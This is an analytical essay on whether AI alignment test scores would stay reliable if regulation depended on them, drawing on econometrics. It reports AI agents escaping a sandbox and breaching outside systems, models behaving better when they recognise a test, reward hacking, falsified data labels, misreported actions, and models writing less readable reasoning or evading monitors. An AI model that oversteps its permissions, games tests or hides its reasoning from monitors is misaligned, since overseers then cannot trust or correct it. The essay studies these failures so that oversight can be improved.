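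Developers can also select for test awareness by accident. Suppose two versions of a model both take unauthorised actions in 10 per cent of the tasks they believe to be real, and in none of those they recognise as tests. One version recognises 10 per cent of the tests and the other 50 per cent, so their measured rates will be 9 and 5 per cent. A developer that picks the better score will choose the second, although the two would behave identically in use. This is developer adaptation if the developer is selecting on the score because it has consequences.

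A model's awareness of being tested makes an indicator misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its voiced awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios built to tempt it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

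The replay experiment in the Astra card gives a rough idea of how much awareness of being tested could matter. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, and had each model redo the last step while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53 per cent. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, and each behaved perfectly whenever it voiced awareness, Astra would have had about 7 per cent fewer flags than Sol, because it voiced awareness more often. For awareness to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to recognise about 55 per cent of the tasks as tests, mostly without saying so.

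That seems unlikely for replays of real work, although Apollo's figures show that such a rate is possible in staged scenarios. When OpenAI also excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness can't account for most of the improvement. Silent awareness might account for more of it. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and the monitor relied partly on that reasoning.

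### Training a model against written rules

Researchers can't easily experiment on AI companies, but they can train a model to pursue a reward under a set of rules, much as a self-interested company might. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems for this purpose. They based 32 on real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They planted a loophole in another 20, and created the remaining 20 by retelling those as stories about invented worlds.

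The model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. A second model worked out what the plan would achieve, and training rewarded the plans that scored best. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the system patched the rules and training continued.

Under the historical rules, the trained model found strategies corresponding to 61 per cent of the fixes that the authorities eventually made. Making the penalties in the scoring criteria up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the model found. In longer runs, its later plans often obeyed the wording of a patch while preserving the mechanism the patch was meant to stop. A regulator that adds a new test for each trick it discovers could face the same problem.

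Training made less difference than the 61 per cent suggests, because sampling many plans from the untrained model covered 54 per cent of the historical fixes. On the planted loopholes, other search methods did at least as well as training. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about them. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism and acknowledge that the simulator and the automated judge simplify how real institutions work.

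The experiment is good evidence that ordinary optimisation can produce gaming without any intention to cheat. It can't show how much gaming to expect from AI developers, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose or built rules with loopholes, and their model had no reputation to protect and no customers who would suffer if it defeated a rule's purpose.

### The incidents of July 2026

Two sets of incidents that came to light in July 2026 allow a crude comparison between alignment assessments and real behaviour. OpenAI agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured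 tests. Mythos 5 had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

In the assessment of Mythos 5 it published in June, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of an earlier preview model and better than that of all its other predecessors. A reader who saw only this ranking would have been surprised by the breaches. The written findings were a better guide, because Anthropic warned in the same summary that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

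Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six days before the disclosure, repeated the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, posed "very low alignment risk". The disclosure does not necessarily contradict that judgement, because Anadolu Agency's report did not name Fable 5 among the models involved, and a very low risk still leaves room for some failures. Some of the faulty tests also dated back to April, before Anthropic published the Mythos 5 assessment, so that assessment can't simply be treated as a failed forecast.

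OpenAI's more useful evidence came after the incident, when the company built a new test from very difficult hacking exercises. It placed a second, easier target in the surrounding system, where the model had no permission to go. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at its highest reasoning setting and without the public version's safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 per cent of the time. A suitable test could therefore have revealed the tendency before the incident. This suggests a gap in what the company was testing and gives no sign that developers had gamed a test that used to work.

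Evaluation awareness may also have made some models behave worse rather than better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noted that in earlier security incidents models from companies other than OpenAI had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may be more reckless because it thinks nothing is at stake. If so, bad behaviour in tests may overstate a model's danger, just as good behaviour may overstate its safety.

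One comparison of this kind can show that an alignment assessment did not rule out serious misbehaviour. It can't establish a correlation between assessments and outcomes, let alone a change in one, because that would require outcomes for many models, some with good assessments and some with bad ones. The incidents also happened during tests, with some protections missing. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the incident is weak evidence of how often its models misbehave for ordinary customers.

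### Do better scores carry over to new tests?

If developers were only training models to pass particular tests, the gains should shrink or vanish on tests that were new to the models. The Astra card includes several such tests. OpenAI built two of them after training had finished, and outside organisations supplied others. Lower figures are better in every row, and OpenAI ran its own three tests at the highest reasoning setting.

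| What the test counts | Who built it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | OpenAI, after training | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round warnings and access restrictions | OpenAI, after training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on the forbidden target in hacking exercises | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
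| Malicious instructions that work within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, a security company | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Unrequested attacks on outside software suppliers, in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first five rows are the best published evidence that Astra's improvement extended beyond familiar tests. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the hacking test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. An honest developer should teach a general lesson and then test whether it holds in a new setting. If it does, the result is closer to improvement than to gaming.

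It is unclear how new these tests were. The same company designed the training and the first three tests, probably with the same idea of good and bad behaviour in mind. Three of the rows, including the one with the worst result, concern cybersecurity or attacks on software, which is a narrow range of situations. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks in the hacking test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

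Some of the card's other comparisons favour the newer model because of how OpenAI chose the cases. The card's fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, consists of attacks that other models had developed to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail against a random 10 per cent of attacks. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, it will fail every time and the new one only 10 per cent of the time. This is the regressional kind of failure, and it can make progress look dramatic without any improvement or gaming. OpenAI acknowledges that the selection lowers the older models' scores. The gains it reports against attackers it had not used in training are more persuasive.

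AISI's result, in the last row, is the opposite of OpenAI's. The institute placed models in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. The Next Web reported that, in results AISI released on 28 September, Astra attacked outside software suppliers more than four times as often as its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* likewise reports that AISI found Astra more likely to make such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The two tests measure roughly the same property, whether a model stays within its permitted scope when a hacking task is too hard, but they rank the same models in opposite orders.

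Astra is a more capable hacker than its predecessor, so it may have completed attacks that the earlier model would have failed to carry out. The conflicting results therefore don't establish that OpenAI's indicator was gamed and AISI's was reliable. AISI also found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced its actions. Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. In one version of the exercise, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A regulator with only one of these tests could have drawn either conclusion about which model was safer, depending on which one it had.

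A model's skill at exploiting rules can also transfer to rules it hasn't seen. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on their historical regulations, its best version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes in unfamiliar rule systems than models trained directly on those systems. So although success on an unseen test is stronger evidence of improvement than success on a familiar one, it may still reflect a model becoming better at working out what tests reward.

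### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At least one valuable product has failed its developer's alignment tests, which would not happen if developers could easily raise any alignment score. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

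This is the strongest evidence that alignment indicators have not lost their meaning. A major launch depended on the tests, and OpenAI acted on the results even though they were unwelcome. It could presumably have trained the model for a few more weeks on scenarios resembling the tests, or used more lenient tests. Mint reports that the company had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. If the tests made the company face a real conflict between usefulness and safety, they were probably measuring something important.

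Anthropic also rated Mythos 5 slightly below an earlier model on alignment and reported that Sonnet 5 fell short of the company's more capable recent models. If companies were simply optimising the published verdict, they would be unlikely to report that a new model was worse than an old one.

The case is weaker as evidence of how well the tests would work under regulation. OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold for passing them, and no statute required it to stop. The summer's incidents also gave it an unusually strong reason to want accurate results, because another public failure after the attack on Hugging Face would have been damaging. It might not have such a strong reason if the main reward were a regulator's approval.

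We can also learn more from a failed test about the model that failed than about the models that passed. Suppose a test catches half of all unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If 40 of 100 models were unsafe, the test would correctly fail 20 of them, but the 80 models that passed would include the other 20. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for OpenAI's tests. The company did not introduce alignment tests that can block internal use of its most capable models until after the July incident, so developers have had only a few months to adapt to rules of this kind.

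## What would make an indicator structural?

OpenAI's tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra when no statute depended on them. If a law made release depend on such tests, they would remain a reliable guide only if the relation between scores and safety were structural, meaning that it would still hold under the new law. Economists have spent decades working out what this requires and how to check it, and much of their work applies to AI.

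### Autonomy

In the chapter *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could work out very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. This relation would be enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction are much more autonomous, because they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens to the others.

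Haavelmo imagined all the structures the economy might realistically have, and called a relation more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of them. He gave no method for finding such relations and considered the search an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge.

He called a relation confluent if it results from combining several others. Such a relation is never more autonomous than the ones it combines, and is usually less so. The relation between an alignment score and later incidents is confluent. It depends on how training shapes the model, which version the developer submits, how the test draws out behaviour, and how closely real use resembles the test, and a change in any of these can break it.

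This weakness is easy to miss in old data. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much its actual variation contributed to the data. In the worked example, gaming ability had a large potential influence on scores but no factual influence until scores earned a reward. A statistician who included it in an equation before then would have found that it explained nothing, and would probably have dropped it. Haavelmo thought this was how economists often threw away the parts of a theory that could have explained a later break.

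### Invariant to which changes?

No relation holds under every possible change. Pressing the brake stops a car, but it may not if someone has cut the brake cable, as the econometrician David Hendry (2017) points out. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) take their definition from Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1962 used "structural" for what stays the same under interventions. Calling a relation structural is therefore incomplete without saying which interventions it holds under.

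Lucas looked for stability in tastes and technology, meaning what people want and what they are able to do. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, uses American football to show how these differ from people's habits. A team normally has four attempts to advance the ball far enough to keep it. Sargent's Houston Oilers almost always kick the ball away on the fourth attempt when they are deep in their own territory, so a spectator could safely predict that they will do so next week. But if the league allowed six attempts, nobody who understood the game would expect them to kick on the fourth, even though the team would still want to win and its kicker would be as good as before.

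An AI developer's tastes include how much it values revenue, reputation and safety. Its technology determines what it costs to make a model safer, or only to make it look safer. In the worked example, changing the reward *w* changes the amounts of gaming and improvement but not the formulas for their costs. A regulator who knew those formulas, and how gaming ability varied between developers, could predict both amounts at any reward.

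### Super exogeneity

In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard proposed a version of this idea that economists can test. They call a variable x super exogenous if the relation that predicts another variable, y, from x stays the same when the process that generates x changes. In *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (1998), Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon explain that if the relation holds after a policy has clearly changed how x behaves, the Lucas critique does not apply to that relation and that change.

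Comparing the relation between alignment scores and incidents before and after a new rule would test super exogeneity, but only if the rule changed scores sharply. If scores hardly changed, finding a stable relation would be only weak evidence that the relation would hold after a larger change.

Even a clear pass would only show that the relation held under the changes that happened. Haavelmo made the same point when he distinguished a relation's persistence in the data from its autonomy, which also depends on whether it would hold under changes that might happen. An indicator could work well for three years because no developer had yet found the easy way to raise it.

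The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, complained that the 1983 definition was ambiguous about which changes count. He proposed a more precise condition:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

An indicator x is structural for an outcome y if the probability of y is the same when somebody sets x from outside as when somebody merely observes x. A barometer fails this condition as a predictor of rain, because rain is more likely when the reading is low, but pushing the needle down doesn't make rain more likely. Most alignment tests resemble barometers, because a model's safety affects its score, but changing the score directly would not make the model safer.

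Pearl's condition is stricter than a regulator needs. A barometer is still a good guide to the weather as long as nobody can move the needle. The regulator therefore has to work out how developers can change the score.

### A definition for alignment indicators

An alignment indicator is structural for a set of developer adaptations if the expected safety of a model with a given score is the same whichever adaptation in the set developers choose. With *s* for real safety, *x* for the indicator and *A* for the set,

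E[s | x, a] = f(x) for every adaptation *a* in *A*

The function *f* may have any shape, but it must not depend on *a*. If *A* also includes carrying on as before, a regulator can estimate *f* from old data and use it under the new rule.

A noisy indicator does not strictly meet this standard, even when all the adaptation is honest. Suppose that in the worked example every developer improves by 0.5 and nobody games the test. The test works exactly as well as before, but the best prediction of safety changes from 0.8x to 0.8x + 0.1. A score of 1 now implies an expected safety of 0.90 instead of 0.80, because the average model is better and a score of 1 probably owes less to luck. This error is small and errs on the side of caution, and a more precise test would reduce it. By contrast, when every developer also gamed the test by 1 point, the expected safety at any given score fell by 0.7. A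 regulator could reasonably settle for an approximately structural indicator if the remaining errors are small and it knows their direction.

### Three ways to resist adaptation

A regulator can try to measure a cause or component of safety, so that improving the indicator makes the system safer whatever the developer's motives. This can fail if the developer responds by weakening another safeguard. Suppose a model attempts 10 unauthorised actions per million tasks, and the company's monitoring system stops nine of them. The regulator rewards a low rate of attempts, which it can measure accurately in real use. The developer trains the model until it makes only 5 attempts per million tasks, then saves money by switching off the monitor. The attempt rate has halved, but 5 unauthorised actions now get through per million tasks instead of one.

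This adaptation resembles what the mortgage lenders did when they stopped collecting soft information. The rate of attempts is structural for adaptations that change only the model's behaviour, but not for those that remove other protections. Measuring how many attempts get through would solve this problem, but the developer could still neglect something else, such as how much damage each action does.

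Another approach is to choose an indicator that costs at least as much to fake as to earn honestly, measured at the last point needed to pass. Suppose a developer needs 2 more points to pass a test, improving a model by *i* points costs i² million dollars, and faking costs $3 million a point. Earning both points honestly costs $4 million, an average of $2 million each. Even though faking costs more than that average, the developer's cheapest plan is to earn 1.5 points honestly for $2.25 million and fake the other half point for $1.5 million, a total of $3.75 million. Improvement gets harder as it continues, and by the end of the second point it costs $4 million per additional point. Faking must cost at least that much before the developer will avoid it altogether.

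Even then, a higher pass mark could bring faking back. If faking costs $4 million a point and the developer needs 3 points, the last bit of honest improvement would cost more than faking, at $6 million per point. The developer could also make faking cheaper. Suppose that for $5 million it can build a tool that generates training scenarios resembling the test and cuts the cost of faking to $0.5 million a point. At the original pass mark, the tool isn't worth building for one model, which the developer can improve honestly for $4 million. But for two models, honest improvement costs $8 million, while using the tool costs about $6.9 million in total. A model that recognises tests may even fake good results at no cost to its developer.

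The third approach is to stop the indicator from influencing training and selection. A regulator might keep a set of scenarios secret and never tell the developer how its model performed. The developer then couldn't train on the scenarios or choose the version that did best on them. But blocking a release because of the results reveals something about them. Suppose the regulator says only "pass" or "fail", and each unsafe version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. A developer that submits 20 unsafe versions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

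Secrecy also doesn't protect an indicator from the side effects of other training. If training models to pass public tests also makes them better at recognising tests in general, they may behave better in the secret scenarios without becoming safer elsewhere. The secret indicator would then be a less reliable measure of safety, even though nobody had tried to raise it.

### Telling gaming from improvement

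To know which adaptations would leave an indicator reliable, a regulator has to know what makes models safer and what only raises their scores. The regulator can't learn this from records of past scores and incidents alone.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half train their models to check their answers before replying. These models score well and have 2 serious incidents per million tasks, while the others score badly and have 6. Checking may make a model safer. Or it may only improve the model's answers in tests, and the developers who add this training may be careful ones who also take other precautions that prevent incidents. If a new rule rewards high scores, all 100 developers will add the training. If checking makes models safer, they should all then have about 2 incidents per million, and a high score will indicate the same incident rate as before. If checking only improves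 test answers, high-scoring models will average 4 incidents per million, twice as many as before the rule.

The old data would be the same in both cases, but an experiment could distinguish the two cases, for example by adding the training to a random half of a group of otherwise identical models. The experimenters would still need a count of incidents in real use or another trustworthy measure of safety.

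John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved a general version of this point in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). They showed that any procedure for designing decision rules that encourage people to improve must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. A regulator therefore can't avoid causal inference by collecting more scores or fitting a more sophisticated curve to them.

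In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi reach the related conclusion that machine learning can pull a proxy away from the true goal when it ignores causal structure. They formally distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, in which a third factor affects both the proxy and the goal; a new structure they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure. The careful developers are an example of ordinary confounding, since their care both raises scores and prevents incidents.

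### Is full invariance impossible?

No test before release can be structural for every way developers might adapt. If developers can change a model's safety without changing its score, the expected safety of models with that score depends on whether they do so. An indicator could avoid this only if its score reflected every change that affects real safety, including changes in how the model behaves where nobody is testing it. For example, a developer can switch off a monitor after the test, which makes the model less safe but leaves its score unchanged.

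Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the more ambitious claim that any optimised AI agent will systematically neglect whatever its evaluation does not cover. Their model adapts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 theory of employees with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent works for its designer, but the same mathematics could describe a developer that answers to a regulator.

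They begin with four assumptions. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy and honesty. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N. The agent responds to the evaluation, and it has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions. They then model the agent as if it gave each dimension this weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

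Here *w* is the dimension's true value to the designer (not the reward in the earlier worked example), *r* is the credit the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Because uncovered dimensions have the lowest weight relative to their true value, the agent never puts more effort into them than the designer would want, and usually puts in less. The result is worse than the best the agent could achieve with the same total effort.

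Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, honesty in test-like situations and honesty everywhere else, and the evaluation covers only the first. If *r* and *w* are 1, λ is 0.5 and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it, the agent devotes 80 per cent of its effort to test-like situations. Compared with an even split, which would maximise total quality, this raises the score from 0.71 to 0.89 but lowers total quality from 1.41 to 1.34.

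This result follows from the model's assumptions, but they are stronger than the phrase "finite evaluation" suggests. The model assumes that the evaluation does not reward some dimensions. A single overall score that rewarded every dimension at its true value would also be a finite evaluation, with K equal to 1, but it would cause no distortion. Nobody knows how to construct such a score for an AI system, so this example shows a limit of the theorem more than it offers a practical solution. The model also fixes the agent's total effort, which excludes the possibility that a rule makes a developer spend more on safety overall.

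Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents that use tools. It also assumes that some pairs of tools interact and that each interaction creates a new dimension of quality. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools at least 1,090. An evaluator who can run one check per tool would cover at most 53 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9 per cent with 100. They prove that, in general, coverage falls towards zero as agents get more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

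They also say that distortion must grow as coverage falls. This doesn't follow from the earlier result they rely on, which shows only that distortion exists. The calculations in this table use equally valuable dimensions and the same values of *w* and λ, and quality is again the square root of effort.

| Share of dimensions covered | Quality lost if each covered dimension earns its true value | Quality lost if a fixed total reward is shared among covered dimensions |
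|---|---|---|
| One half | 5% | 11% |
| One tenth | 4% | 45% |
| One hundredth | 0.5% | 80% |

When each covered dimension earns its true value, the loss almost disappears at very low coverage, because the evaluation then has little effect on the agent's incentives. The loss instead grows as coverage falls if the total reward stays the same and is concentrated on fewer dimensions. A pass mark on a narrow test could have this effect, since the whole reward for approval would depend on the few things the test measures.

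Wang and Huang further conjecture that an agent will start spending effort on making itself harder to evaluate once its capability passes some threshold. They also conjecture that, if so, there may be a range in which a more capable agent produces worse results for its designer. They offer a partial argument for the threshold but say that a complete proof would need a condition they have not verified in general.

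An indicator could still be structural for a limited set of adaptations. The theorem compares an agent's effort with an ideal under one fixed evaluation, whereas a structural relation has to stay the same across regimes. If developers neglected the same things to the same extent under every rule, an incomplete indicator could still predict safety reliably. But in Wang and Huang's model, agents move effort from what the test doesn't measure to what it does, and few incomplete indicators could remain reliable under that adaptation.

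### Drift in structural parameters

Economists responded to the Lucas critique by building models from tastes and technology, and many central banks now use them. The parameters of these models are supposed to be structural. The models often include Calvo pricing, in which each firm has a fixed chance of choosing a new price in any quarter. If the chance is one in four, a price lasts four quarters on average.

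Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez tested whether such parameters stay fixed. They fitted a model to 184 quarters of American data and let the parameters vary. In their estimates, firms reconsidered prices more often as inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s, and less often as it fell in the 1980s and 1990s. This makes sense, because leaving a price unchanged for a year costs a shop much more when inflation is 10 per cent than when it is 2 per cent. The supposedly structural parameter seems to reflect a decision that depends on inflation, and therefore on policy. The economists concluded that structural parameters are less structural than economists often claim, but acknowledged that their short sample made the estimates imprecise.

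Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, was not convinced that the pricing parameters had drifted, because the original paper let only one parameter vary at a time. If the central bank's policy had changed but the model held it fixed, the effects could have shown up as false drift in a pricing parameter. In work with Argia Sbordone, Cogley let the long-run trend in inflation change and found that constant pricing parameters fitted the data well, but he considered the question open. *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, by Rust, raises the broader possibility that policy affects every parameter.

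AI regulators have more reason to worry about drift in technology than in tastes. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez observe that firms develop new technologies deliberately, in response to prices. Similarly, a rule that makes a good alignment score valuable gives developers a reason to look for easier ways to get one. The worked example assumed that gaming ability stayed the same when the reward rose. If a reward of 2 led every developer to double its gaming ability, the slope of safety on the indicator would fall to 0.08 instead of 0.24. A regulator who had measured gaming ability perfectly before the rule, and assumed it was structural, would have overestimated the slope by a factor of three.

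## Which alignment indicators come closest to being structural?

No test before release can remain reliable under every adaptation, so it is more useful to compare indicators by which adaptations each can withstand and how much the adaptations it can't withstand would cost a developer. Nobody has published what it costs to game an alignment indicator, so most of the costs here are rough judgements, though developers have disclosed a few relevant figures.

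### Behavioural tests

A developer can improve its model's results in staged situations by training on similar ones, or by submitting whichever version happens to do best. A company that trains frontier models already has the staff and equipment for both, so this may take only a few extra weeks of work. But nobody knows how to reliably make a model behave well everywhere.

Most existing tests are easy to train towards. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover, and 170 dealt only with known risks and predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of a known type of risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one got past the model's refusals. Training against such a search is harder than training against a fixed list, and more likely to produce a real improvement. Only two benchmarks looked for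 entirely unforeseen behaviour.

A developer can also exploit the way a test counts failures. Suppose a model gives 90 rude answers and 10 dangerous ones in 10,000 conversations. If the developer eliminates 80 of the rude answers, the failure rate falls by 80 per cent, but the model still gives all 10 dangerous answers. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the distinctions in just 14 of those.

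In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine what evaluators must assume when they infer safety from tests of dangerous capabilities. A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model would need the tested skill to cause the harm in question. Evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for human criminals, whose methods they can study. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a method that no human has considered. Alignment tests depend on the even stronger assumption that a model which behaves well in staged situations will also do so in real ones.

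Testers can avoid some of these problems by writing new tests after training, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. The developer can't have trained the model on such a test, though it can train the next model on something similar. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is harder to avoid. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase and current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further.

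OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that would block further work. Test recognition would then become another alignment indicator with consequences. If developers counted only the awareness that a model puts into words, a model could meet the limit by no longer mentioning tests, even if it still recognised them.

Behavioural tests are close to structural when training changes how a model behaves everywhere, but not when developers train or select models to do well on the test, which usually takes less effort.

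### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

A model's written reasoning is informative because of how developers train the model. A model usually does better on a hard problem if it writes down intermediate steps, and training that rewards only correct answers encourages whatever steps lead to them, so making those steps look innocent earns no extra reward. But if the developer starts penalising reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by no longer mentioning it.

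Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning on 90 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning will flag those 90, and only 10 of the 910 unflagged tasks, about 1 per cent, will involve cheating. After the developer has trained against the flagged text, the model might cheat on 60 tasks and mention it in 6. Cheating has then fallen by 40 per cent, but the number of flags has fallen by 93 per cent. Clean reasoning is now much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because 54 of the 994 unflagged tasks, about 5 per cent, involve cheating.

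This kind of gaming takes almost no effort. A developer that already scores answers with an automated grader only has to give the grader the reasoning as well, and could do so without meaning to game anything. In guidelines from late September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

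Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. Earlier that month, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, though the company thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

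Astra also did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, so it may be a better-behaved model whose reasoning is harder to read. But some of the evidence for its good behaviour came from monitors that read its reasoning. If a monitor caught 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of the next model's, the number of flags would halve even if the two models behaved identically. This example is extreme, because OpenAI's monitors also examine a model's actions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

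A developer can also make written reasoning less informative by changing the model's design. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. A rule about graders would not prevent such a design change, which a company might make purely to improve performance. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

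Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring valuable but "fragile". In November 2026 he proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a suitable milestone, "a successor to CoT monitors".

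A limit of this kind would give developers a very large reward for good monitoring results. They could earn it by building better monitors or by testing them on misbehaviour that is easy to spot. Written reasoning is therefore informative when developers adapt in ways that reward only outcomes and don't change the model's need to write things down. Nobody can confirm from the text alone that a developer has adapted only in these ways.

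### Internal activity

Researchers might collect examples of a model obeying and breaking access rules, then train a probe to recognise the internal activity that accompanies the violations, so that they don't have to rely on what the model writes. OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes check the activity behind every token, or small piece of text, that a model produces, and pass suspicious cases to other models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the whole system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

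Some evidence suggests that the system works. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack and found that the new monitors would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet because of an error in how DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, was configured. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

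The September incident is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack and knew what that attack looked like. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed, since the other layers might have caught both incidents without them.

Internal measurements can reveal things that do not appear in a model's text, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. But a probe is a reduced-form relation, which researchers estimate from one model's activity after a particular course of training. Further training can change how the network represents the same idea, so a probe may stop working even if nobody has tried to defeat it.

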